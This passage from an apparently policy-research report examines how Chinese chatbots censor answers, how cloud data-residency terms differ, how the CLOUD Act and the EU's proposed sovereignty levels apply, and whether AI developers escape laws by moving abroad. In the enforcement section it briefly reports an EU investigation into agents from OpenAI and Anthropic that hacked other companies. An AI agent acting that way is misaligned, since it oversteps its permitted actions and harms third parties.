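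### Chinese models at home and abroad

Many Chinese developers publish a model's weights and also run their own chatbot or API. Comparing the two can show which restrictions come from the hosted service and which come from the model.

Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the hosted version wrote several paragraphs about the repression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and then replaced them with a stock message. Small versions of R1 running on a user's own computer censored such topics much less consistently. Axios' *How DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed in our hands-on test* (2025) reports that American companies also hosted R1 on their own servers, so people could use the model without the DeepSeek app.

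*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 test of five chatbots. The researchers used 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each question five times. They also examined the traffic between the chatbot and the user's computer, which let them distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a separate filter. The table shows the share of questions that a filter blocked at least once.

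| Chatbot | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The questions were meant to trigger censorship, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. A low rate doesn't mean that a chatbot answers freely, because the model may refuse or repeat the official position. The downloadable versions of these models don't have the filters, which shows that a company can change a service's outputs without changing the model.

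The filters on users' questions were very consistent, but those on the models' answers were not. Of 349 questions that triggered an answer filter, only 29 did so on all five attempts. When someone asked Qwen who leads China, its servers sent an answer naming Xi Jinping to the user's computer, but the chatbot then displayed a warning instead.

These filters also operate outside mainland China, so they are not a regional version in the usual sense. Ablove and colleagues repeated the tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and saw no difference in how the filters worked. They didn't compare these places with mainland China, where blocking may be heavier. Still, someone in Seoul apparently gets a service built for Chinese censorship rules. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that Chinese exports could produce a "Beijing effect" like this one. The Interim Measures don't seem to require filtering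 abroad, since they exclude services that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. The companies may have decided that a separate foreign version wasn't worth the cost.

Foreign businesses can encounter unexpected refusals when they use Chinese models. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about companies' annual reports. Three DeepSeek models, used through DeepSeek's own API, refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese liquor company whose report quotes Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its developer's API, including six about Nintendo that had no political content. It answered all 20 when the same requests went through an intermediary. Refusals were rare overall, with 18 remaining in the final results from 23,736 attempts by the Chinese models.

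An intermediary doesn't always remove the filter. The same study put its financial questions to Qwen3 Max through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and got no refusals. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which also used OpenRouter, received errors from Qwen3 Max on sensitive questions about Taiwan. It attributes them to a filter that stopped the questions before they reached the model.

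Some restrictions are in a model's weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three Western models didn't treat as harmful. The censorship persisted when people ran R1 on their own machines. In about 97% of cases, R1 gave a standardised answer favourable to China instead of refusing. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model censored far fewer of the same prompts, so DeepSeek could evidently build a capable model with less censorship in its weights.

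A model can also behave differently in different languages. Tests by NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. If this comes from training, a developer can put something like a regional version inside a single model. But language is a poor substitute for location, since someone writing in Chinese in Vancouver would get the censored answers and someone writing in English in Shanghai would get the less censored ones.

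After a developer releases a model's weights, other people can change the restrictions in them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that edited DeepSeek's R1 so that it answered political questions while keeping most of its other abilities. In effect, they made a foreign version without DeepSeek's help. Their edits couldn't change what DeepSeek had trained R1 on, so a training summary for the edited model would still have to start with DeepSeek's data.

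## What do data-localisation rules change about where models run?

Some laws regulate where users' data may go, but not a model's answers. A developer can often comply by running the same model in a different data centre. But people use "data localisation" for three different requirements, and a data centre in Frankfurt, for example, meets some of them much better than others.

### Three demands about data

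Strictly defined, data localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. Russia has had such a law since 2015. A company that collects personal data from Russian citizens must record and store it in databases in Russia, and since July 2025 the law has expressly forbidden using foreign databases for this step. The company may then send a copy abroad under separate transfer rules. A chatbot developer could therefore store its Russian users' conversations in Moscow and, if it met the transfer rules, run the model in Finland.

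The GDPR limits transfers of personal data to countries outside Europe, in Articles 44 to 49, but doesn't require anyone to keep data in Europe. A company may send personal data abroad if the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately, or if the company uses safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework currently allows transfers to American companies that have joined it. The Court of Justice struck down the previous arrangement in its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment because of American surveillance powers. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that worries about data location became more prominent after that judgment. Many European customers now ask for local processing even when the law would let them send the data to the United States.

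The third demand is freedom from foreign control. A company can keep every file in Germany and still depend on an American supplier that must obey American orders. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, would write this demand into law for much of the public sector. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* points out that the suspension of a leading American model nine days after the proposal made the worry much more concrete.

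### What happens to a prompt

Suppose a doctor in Hamburg uploads a PDF of a patient's file to a chatbot and asks for a summary. A server decrypts the request, checks the doctor's login and routes the request. Another program extracts the text from the PDF. The trained model then writes the summary, a step called inference, which usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The service may save the conversation so the doctor can reopen it, and may keep a separate log to detect abuse. If a filter flags the request, an employee may read it.

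Data residency is a provider's promise to keep a customer's data in a chosen region, and it rarely covers all of these steps. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes two promises to eligible business customers, one about where OpenAI stores conversations and files and the other about where GPUs process them. Neither covers logins, routing or extracting text from PDF and Word files, which may all happen outside the chosen region. The patient's whole file could therefore pass through a computer outside Europe before a model in Europe summarises it.

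Smaller firms get less control over where their data is handled. OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* explains that Business customers can choose only where OpenAI stores their main content. The choice doesn't affect where the model runs, and safety and abuse-monitoring data stays in the United States.

The terms for OpenAI's API are stricter in some ways. If a customer uses the European address, OpenAI both decrypts the request and runs the model in Europe. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. A customer who wants European residency must first get approval for special controls, most of which keep nearly all of its content out of those logs. Even under these controls, OpenAI keeps an image for human review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw the controls from a particular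 customer, for particular models, to investigate severe risks.

| Service | Where the customer can make the model run | Where saved content can stay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | US, Europe or United Arab Emirates | Ten regions, including the UK, India and Japan |
| Anthropic's own API | US only, or anywhere | US |
| Google Cloud | EU, US or certain countries, depending on the model | The location the customer chose |
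| Microsoft Foundry | Anywhere, the EU or US zone, or one region, depending on the model | The geography the customer chose |

Anthropic's *Data residency* describes no way to keep data in Europe through the company's own API. European customers who want that have to buy Claude through a cloud company, and Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Amazon's and Google's clouds as options.

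A cloud region's name can mislead customers about where a model runs. Google Cloud processes requests sent to its Frankfurt address within Germany for some models and anywhere in the EU for others. It makes no promise about where it processes requests sent to its "global" addresses. Microsoft's EU zone includes Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members. Microsoft's terms used to keep a regional deployment's processing in the region the customer chose, but later wording quoted by TIMEWELL, a consultancy, allows processing to move between regions in the same geography. A customer that needs processing to stay in one particular city has to check the terms for each model and recheck them when they change.

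### How companies respond

Developers usually offer regional storage first and regional processing later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), business customers could store data in Europe from February 2025, but in-region GPU processing for ChatGPT came only in January 2026. Regional storage is easier to offer because disks are cheap, while regional inference ties up scarce GPUs.

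Some cloud companies have built separate European operations. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, and EU residents run it separately from Amazon's other regions. In France, a company controlled by the defence group Thales runs Google's cloud software in its own data centres. Customers who use separate clouds may not get the newest models. In early 2026, Microsoft didn't offer Anthropic's models in any of its sovereign clouds.

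China's localisation rules led Apple to use a local partner, and a company in Guizhou has run iCloud for Apple's users in mainland China since 2018. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 after a court found that it hadn't moved Russian users' data to Russia, as the country's localisation law required.

A customer can also install a model with downloadable weights, such as one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, on its own machines, so that no prompt has to leave the building. The customer then has to buy and maintain the hardware, and usually has to accept a weaker model than the best ones available through an API.

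### The newest models often lack a region

Residency rules can delay access to a model that is already on sale in the same country. Microsoft says its global deployments get new models and features first, so customers who need a particular zone often wait.

InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft made Claude models generally available on Foundry in the summer of 2026 without a European data zone. Europeans could send requests to an address in Sweden, but the model might run anywhere. One practitioner said a big Dutch bank had barred its staff from using Claude through Foundry for this reason. Anthropic's page still lists European residency on Foundry as "coming soon". The bank could have bought Claude from Amazon or Google, but it would have had to approve another supplier.

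Google has released models in the same order. In August 2026, business users of its Gemini Enterprise app in the EU could get Gemini 3.6 Flash only through the global region, according to Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions*. An administrator could turn the model on after accepting a warning about where the data would go. Some American customers could keep the model's processing in the US.

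OpenAI offers processing in the United Arab Emirates for only three older text models from the GPT-5 series, while customers in Europe and the US can use GPT-6 models. OpenAI doesn't offer either of GPT-6 Astra's two faster modes with European residency, but it offers the fastest one with American residency.

These gaps look more like a shortage of regional capacity than a response to European law. In the forum post *US Regions critical (not global endpoint)*, a Google Cloud customer with American health records complained that they couldn't use Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 because neither had an American region either. European law can't explain the missing American regions, though this is only one customer's report.

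GovAI's dataset probably leaves out most of these delays, since Claude was already on sale in Europe when the Dutch bank refused to use it. So the share of releases that reach regulated European customers on time is probably lower than GovAI's 89%, though nobody seems to have measured it.

### What does staying in one region cost?

OpenAI adds 10% to API prices when a customer uses data residency with a model released since 5 March 2026. A hospital group that spends €300,000 a year on such a model would pay another €30,000. OpenAI charges nothing extra for residency in ChatGPT Enterprise.

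Anthropic also charges 10% more, but for keeping inference in the United States. The surcharge is therefore better understood as the price of not being able to use whichever data centre has room than as simply the price of European regulation. Suppose Europe needs 100 GPUs during its working day while America needs 40, and the numbers reverse during America's working day. One shared pool needs 140 GPUs, but two separate pools need 200, or 43% more. If most of a developer's customers accept global routing, it can offer residency to the rest for far less than 43% extra.

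The surcharge leaves out some costs, such as engineers' time. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes an organisation that required all of Claude's processing to happen in London. Its advisers first tried the newest method of accessing Claude on Amazon's cloud, but ran into a limitation and went back to an older method.

Estimates for whole economies are older and rougher. In *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014), Bauer and colleagues at ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, used a trade model to simulate the effects of data rules that seven governments had proposed or adopted. They put the loss at 0.4% of GDP in the EU, 1.1% in China and 1.7% in Vietnam. The 10% surcharge is a better guide to what a buyer of AI services will pay, because the GDP figures are modelled rather than observed, cover privacy and security rules as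 well as localisation, and predate chatbots by years.

### A German hospital moves to Frankfurt

Suppose a public hospital in Germany uses an American company's model, which runs in Virginia, to sort emergency patients by urgency. The hospital now asks the company to run the same model in Frankfurt.

Section 393 of Book V of Germany's Social Code lets hospitals process health data in the cloud in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has approved. The company processing the data must also have an establishment in Germany and meet a security standard. A hospital may still prefer a data centre in Frankfurt, so that a later court ruling against transfers to the US would not interrupt its emergency department.

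| Part of the service | Has it moved to Germany? |
|---|---|
| Saved prompts and answers | Yes |
| Inference | Yes, if the contract promises Germany and not just Europe |
| Logins, routing and text extraction | Only if the contract covers them |
| Abuse logs and human review | Only if the contract covers them |
| Billing and account records | Often not |
| Control over the model and its updates | No |
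| The company's duty to obey American courts | No |
| Use of the output | It was always in Germany |

If an outside contractor in Seattle opens a log stored in Frankfurt to review it, European regulators treat this as a transfer to the US, even though the file stays on a disk in Germany. A hospital should therefore ask who can read its data, as well as where the data is stored.

### The reach of the CLOUD Act

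The CLOUD Act is a 2018 American law on police access to electronic data. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that a technology company served with a US warrant must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The law ended a Supreme Court case in which Microsoft had resisted a warrant for emails stored in Ireland.

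*Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out that the Act doesn't define "possession, custody, or control". An American company that runs its own data centre in Frankfurt almost certainly controls the hospital's saved prompts. It is much less clear that Google controls data in the French data centres that Thales' company runs.

US authorities can sometimes obtain data held by a European supplier. Inside Privacy (2019) explains that if the supplier has an American subsidiary, they can demand data from the subsidiary, including data held by the European parent if the subsidiary has control over it.

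A US warrant for message contents requires probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime, so prosecutors can't use one to browse a hospital's files, and they would rarely want a German patient's triage score. The hospital's supplier could still have to choose between disobeying an American court and breaking European law, because under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order isn't enough by itself to justify a transfer unless an international agreement supports it.

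The hospital can reduce the amount of data the supplier could hand over by using a service that doesn't save prompts. Encrypting saved data with the hospital's own keys also helps, but it has two limits. First, OpenAI accepts keys managed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a customer that uses another system has to synchronise its keys to one of them. An American company would therefore also hold the key to a German hospital's data. Second, encrypting saved conversations doesn't hide a new prompt from the system that has to answer it. Installing a model on the hospital's own servers avoids both limits.

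### Europe's proposed sovereignty levels

The Commission acknowledges in its proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act that data localisation has only partly met the need for sovereignty. Three non-European companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, and foreign laws apply to them even when their servers are in Europe.

The proposal would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) describes the requirements, and the last column of the table shows how they would apply to the hospital's American supplier.

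| Level | Main requirements | Could the Frankfurt service qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Probably |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU, and measures to prevent foreign access to data | Only if the measures worked against US warrants |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with an exception for companies from approved countries | Only under the exception |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or its software | No |

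The level 3 exception requires, among other things, that the foreign country be unable to force cloud companies to disrupt their services. The United States would have trouble meeting that condition.

Every public customer would need at least level 1, with very narrow exceptions. A member state's risk assessment could require a higher level in some sectors, including health, so the hospital might have to change supplier even though its data is already in Germany. Level 4 could also exclude a European cloud that runs an American model, if the model counts as part of the service's software.

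ICLE, an American research centre that criticises the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, argues that complete insulation from foreign control isn't realistically available for the most important AI services. It cites the Commission's estimate that only about 10% of public-sector uses would need the highest levels of insulation, but expects the share to grow. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion have nearly the opposite worry, concluding in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the Act would probably leave Europe as dependent on foreign clouds as before. Both groups could be right about different customers, since strict rules for a few uses would leave most public contracts open to American companies.

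The Act was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reported that critics, mostly from outside Europe, considered it discriminatory.

### Why local servers don't avoid the output rule

Moving the model from Virginia to Frankfurt removes one reason to transfer patients' data to the US, which helps the hospital comply with the GDPR. The AI Act applies in either location, because the hospital is a deployer in the Union and its supplier placed the triage system on the Union market by selling it to the hospital.

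The output rule matters if the supplier doesn't sell the hospital any software. Suppose an American company runs the triage system itself and sends back only a score for each patient, which is close to the outsourcing case in recital 22. German nurses use the scores to decide whom to treat first, so the output is used in the Union. Moving the company's computers from Virginia to Frankfurt doesn't change where the scores are used. The move could even weaken the company's position, because a supplier that rents a German data centre for a German hospital can hardly argue that it didn't foresee use in Europe.

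The output rule doesn't apply if a hospital in Ohio rents computers in Frankfurt to sort its own patients and nobody in the EU uses the scores or is affected by them. But the GDPR may still impose duties on the company that runs the Frankfurt data centre, because it is established there.

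## Can a developer escape a law by moving abroad?

Moving abroad frees a developer from a law only if the move changes whatever made the law apply. Suppose a developer moves from Paris to Dubai. If a law applies because people in the EU use the outputs of the developer's system, the developer stays under that law for as long as they keep using them. But if a law applies because the developer trains its models in France, the developer can avoid it by training them in Dubai instead.

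| What the law depends on | Close the local offices | Train elsewhere | Stop serving the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company is established | Avoids the law | No effect | No effect |
| Where training takes place | No effect | Avoids the law for later models | No effect |
| Where the company offers the product | No effect | No effect | Avoids the law |
| Where someone uses the output | No effect | No effect | Avoids the law unless outputs still arrive from abroad |

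Moving abroad can still make a law harder to enforce. French authorities can search an office in Paris and freeze a French bank account. In Dubai they would need help from the local courts, and courts generally don't collect another state's fines.

### Clearview's European fines

The case of Clearview AI, an American company, is one of the clearest examples of what happens when European authorities fine a company with no offices or assets in Europe. Clearview copies photos of faces from websites and social media and lets its customers, mainly police forces, search them for a match. It doesn't build frontier models, and it was fined under the GDPR, not an AI law.

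The Italian, Greek and French data-protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. By late 2025, none of the four had announced collecting the money. The French authority had added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview hadn't shown that it was obeying the original order. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable and said it had no office or customers in the EU.

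The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that Clearview had no presence in the UK and no British police customers. Clearview appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal ruled in its favour in October 2023.

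Clearview won because of who its customers were, not because it was abroad. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal found Clearview within the GDPR's territorial scope but outside its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law covers. Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies and their contractors, and the tribunal thought the GDPR didn't cover a service for them.

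In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. The ICO won on three of its four grounds, and A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* reports that Clearview's other objections to the fine went back to the lower tribunal. In December 2025, more than three and a half years after the fine, Clearview got permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, so the courts still hadn't settled whether the ICO could fine the company.

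Even after a final victory, the ICO would have to find Clearview assets in Britain to collect its fine, because American courts normally refuse to enforce foreign fines. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. That could be a more serious threat than another fine, because managers sometimes travel to Europe even if their company owns nothing there.

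The AI Act might do less against Clearview than the GDPR. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying photos from the internet. But if a sheriff in Texas searches for a face and finds a woman in Lille, the sheriff uses the output in Texas. The Act might not apply unless a court accepted the broader reading of the output rule, under which the woman's location matters. The GDPR can apply wherever Clearview's customers are, because Clearview monitors people in the Union.

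### What a fine costs a company that isn't there

The formula for ignoring a law, *P* − *q* × *F*, assumes that the developer pays every fine. For an absent company it should be

*P* − *q* × *r* × *F*

where *r* is the share of the fine that the authority can collect. In the earlier example of a market worth €20 million a year, the developer had a 10% chance of a €1.5 billion fine. If the authority could collect only 5% of it, the expected cost would fall from €150 million to €7.5 million. Ignoring the law would then earn €12.5 million a year, while complying or building a regional version would still lose money.

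*r* depends on which of the company's assets a court can reach. The Commission's fines are enforceable in every member state, so a court could order a developer's customers in Lyon to hand over the money they owe the developer. A developer with European sales therefore can't disregard a fine as easily as Clearview can. But a court can take only the assets it can reach, so the amount an absent company loses depends mostly on its European business.

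That favours small foreign developers over large ones. OpenAI and Google have offices, staff and many paying customers in the EU, and would still have them if they moved their headquarters from California to Singapore.

### DeepSeek's answer to Italy

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante had sent it questions on 28 January. According to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied on 29 January that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores.

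The two parts of DeepSeek's reply don't fit together well. DeepSeek had to remove its app from the Italian stores, which means it had been offering the app to Italians. It could have made a better argument about its website, since a site that is merely accessible in Italy doesn't necessarily target people there.

When the Garante's staff checked on 30 January, the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy. It found that DeepSeek had failed, among other things, to explain its legal basis for using personal data and to appoint an EU representative. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

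The Garante's *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025) uses the word "block" for an order addressed only to the two Chinese companies behind the service. The order didn't require Italian internet providers to cut off the website. Dataconomy's *The first stone Italy blocks DeepSeek over data privacy concerns* (2025) reported a day later that some people who had already downloaded the app still got answers.

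The app's removal from the app stores probably had more practical effect than the order, because it kept new users from getting the app in the usual way. DeepSeek says it removed the app itself. If it hadn't, authorities could have pressed Apple and Google, which have offices and a great deal of revenue in Europe.

The order also did not affect the use of DeepSeek's published weights. An engineer in Turin who runs DeepSeek's R1 model on her own computer sends DeepSeek no personal data, so DeepSeek has no processing to stop.

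### The AI Act's tools against foreign model providers

The European Commission has had stronger powers over model providers since 2 August 2026. It lists these as requesting information, getting access to a model for testing, ordering providers to reduce risks, imposing fines, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It says it reserves these powers for cases where informal "technical compliance dialogues", its first choice, aren't enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the formal powers as a sequence starting with requests for information under Article 91.

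The authorised representative makes these powers easier to use against a foreign provider. Representatives keep a copy of the model's technical documentation and answer the AI Office's questions. If they think the provider is breaking the Act, they must resign and tell the AI Office why. A representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe, but the fines for model providers don't extend to their representatives.

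How well each tool works depends on whether the provider earns money in Europe.

| Tool | Provider with paying European customers | Provider that only publishes free weights |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Hard to ignore | Easy to ignore |
| Access for testing | Needs the provider's help | The Commission can download the model |
| Fine | Collectable, at least in part | Probably uncollectable |
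| Withdrawal or recall | Ends European sales | Removes official downloads at most |

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a provider may be fined for failing to answer a request, giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove an underlying violation first, which would be difficult if the evidence were on servers in another country.

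### What the Commission has done so far

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the first formal requests, which Mätzler dates to 24 August, went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

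On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission hadn't previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Their availability there matters because a recall takes a model off the Union market but can't make a developer stop running it in California.

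In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. One possible objection is that an agent in an internal test may run on a model the developer hasn't placed on the EU market. The Commission could respond by citing its guideline on internal use, but a court might not accept it.

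The Commission has shown that it will question foreign providers, but no fine or recall under the model rules seems to have become public by early December 2026. It therefore hasn't yet had to make an unwilling provider pay a fine or withdraw a model.

The summaries of training data suggest where that might happen. In August, AIAL counted 39 published summaries and another 20 that it thought were missing. Only one of the published summaries came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had all recently released models.

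The count is only weak evidence for one explanation, that Chinese developers have less to lose in Europe and expect the Commission to have trouble collecting a fine. AIAL found even the big American companies' summaries only after a long search, so it may have missed some Chinese ones. Some providers may also dispute that they placed a model on the EU market. American companies with a large European business also had gaps. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AIAL acknowledges that this could be lawful if Sol is built on Luna and isn't different enough to count as a separate model.

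### Training in Japan and selling in Europe

Copyright is the best test of whether a developer can escape a law by moving its training abroad. Training a model involves copying books, articles and images, and the law of the country where the copying takes place normally applies.

EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) if they have lawful access to the works. Rights holders can opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Japan's rules are less restrictive, so a developer might do all its copying there, ignore the European opt-outs and then offer the finished model in the EU.

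In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025), João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, examines this case, which he takes from the law professor Alexander Peukert. Quintais considers it uncertain whether a European court could hear a rights holder's claim. If one did, it would have to apply Japanese law to the training, and the developer would probably win.

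Recital 106 of the AI Act is meant to close this gap. Article 53(1)(c) requires model providers to have a copyright policy, which must cover opt-outs in particular. According to the recital, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe from lower copyright standards abroad. Whether the recital has any legal force matters a great deal, because nearly every frontier developer trains outside the EU.

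Quintais thinks the recital has little legal effect, because a recital can't create a new duty and the article requires compliance only with EU copyright law. If that law doesn't apply to copying in Japan, the developer has no duty under it there. He also rejects the argument that training and selling are parts of one process with a link to Europe, because both copyright law and the AI Act treat them as separate activities.

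Some scholars have proposed, as a compromise, that the duty should apply if the developer copied material from servers in the EU. Quintais doubts this would work. Many websites keep copies on servers around the world so that pages load faster, and a developer often can't tell which server sent it a page. In a case about where to sue, the Court of Justice held that a server whose location is uncertain isn't a good enough basis for jurisdiction.

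Supporters of the recital see it as a condition for entering the market. On this view, the EU is deciding which models companies may sell in Lyon, not regulating copying in Tokyo. It already restricts food in a similar way, for instance by refusing imported beef from cattle treated with growth hormones.

Quintais's case is strong for copyright claims and weaker for the AI Act. Article 53(1)(c) mentions opt-outs specifically, and a French newspaper's opt-out exists whether a developer copies the newspaper's articles in Paris or Tokyo. A court could therefore say that the recital explains Article 53(1)(c) rather than adding to it. But the provision's general reference to EU copyright law supports Quintais, and the Court of Justice hasn't decided the point. He wrote the paper for a Lisbon Council project that Meta and Google supported. Both companies would benefit from his reading, though he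 states that he worked independently.

Even if the recital has force, it helps the newspaper only indirectly. The newspaper can't sue under the AI Act, and the Commission would keep any fine. The newspaper can complain to the AI Office and hope that a provider starts respecting opt-outs to avoid enforcement. A developer that trains in Japan can therefore probably escape European copyright claims over the training, but may still break the AI Act.

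Moving to a country with looser rules has risks too. Quintais points out that American developers depend on fair use, an open-ended exception that the courts are still applying to AI training case by case. A developer could leave the EU, where the opt-out rule is fairly clear, and end up in years of litigation.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British case shows how much the place of training can matter even when the developer hasn't moved its headquarters. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI for using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. But Getty had no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* reports that Getty dropped the training claim during the trial.

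Getty then relied on a rule against importing infringing copies. The rule stops people from making pirated DVDs abroad, where British copyright law doesn't apply, and bringing them into Britain to sell. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains Getty's argument that Stability would have infringed Getty's copyright by making the model's weights in the UK, so distributing them there was like selling the DVDs.

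The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the judge accepted that the rule can cover intangible things, so it didn't matter that people download the model instead of buying a disc. But she held the weights weren't an infringing copy, because they didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

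The ruling doesn't make it lawful to train on British photographs abroad. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes that the judge added wording to her order to clarify that she hadn't decided the training claim. She also let Getty appeal on the import rule, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026. A win for Getty would make training abroad much less useful for avoiding British law, because selling the resulting model in Britain could itself be an infringement.

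Training abroad also doesn't protect a developer from claims over what its model produces. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable if answers from its Gemini chatbot infringe copyright. The Court doesn't have to follow this opinion, but if it does, a chatbot that reproduces a Hungarian news article for a reader in Budapest could infringe EU copyright wherever Google trained the model.

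### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, is one of the few well-documented cases of an AI company moving to another country. It began in Wuhan and Beijing and became famous in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta bought it in December for about $2 billion.

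No one outside Manus seems to know which law, if any, it wanted to avoid. It had three possible reasons to move, none of them a law about AI outputs. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests the first two. US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI companies, and the Treasury had reportedly been looking into an investment in Manus by the Californian firm Benchmark. US export controls also restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The third is that Manus built its agent partly on Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China.

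The move didn't put Manus beyond the reach of Chinese law. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, as Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports. On 27 April the country's main economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale, in a single sentence that gave no reasons. Based on which office issued the order, O'Melveny infers that it relied on China's rules for reviewing *foreign* investment on national-security grounds, although Manus was by then a Singaporean company. The order referred to the Manus "project", not to any particular company, which suggests that the agency cared about where the technology and its makers came from rather than where Manus was registered.

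China had more leverage over Manus than the European authorities had over Clearview. Gordon cites a Financial Times report that China had barred Manus's two co-founders from leaving the country. Meta had already absorbed Manus's staff, and the earlier investors had received their money, so it was unclear how anyone could reverse the sale. Even so, Manus announced on 11 August that it would operate independently again. Alliance News' *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that the separation meant deleting some data going back to late December.

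Manus is only one start-up, so it can't show how often AI companies move to avoid a law, and it isn't a frontier developer. Companies that anticipate a problem may never have to move, because they can start abroad. Gordon expects some Chinese founders to start in Singapore or the United States, because those who stay in China give up American money and chips, and those who leave later may face the same treatment as Manus. The AI Act gives European founders much less reason to start abroad, since a company that starts in Singapore and sells its model in Lyon has the same duties as one that starts in Lyon.

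## What happens when the developer's own government restricts foreign access?

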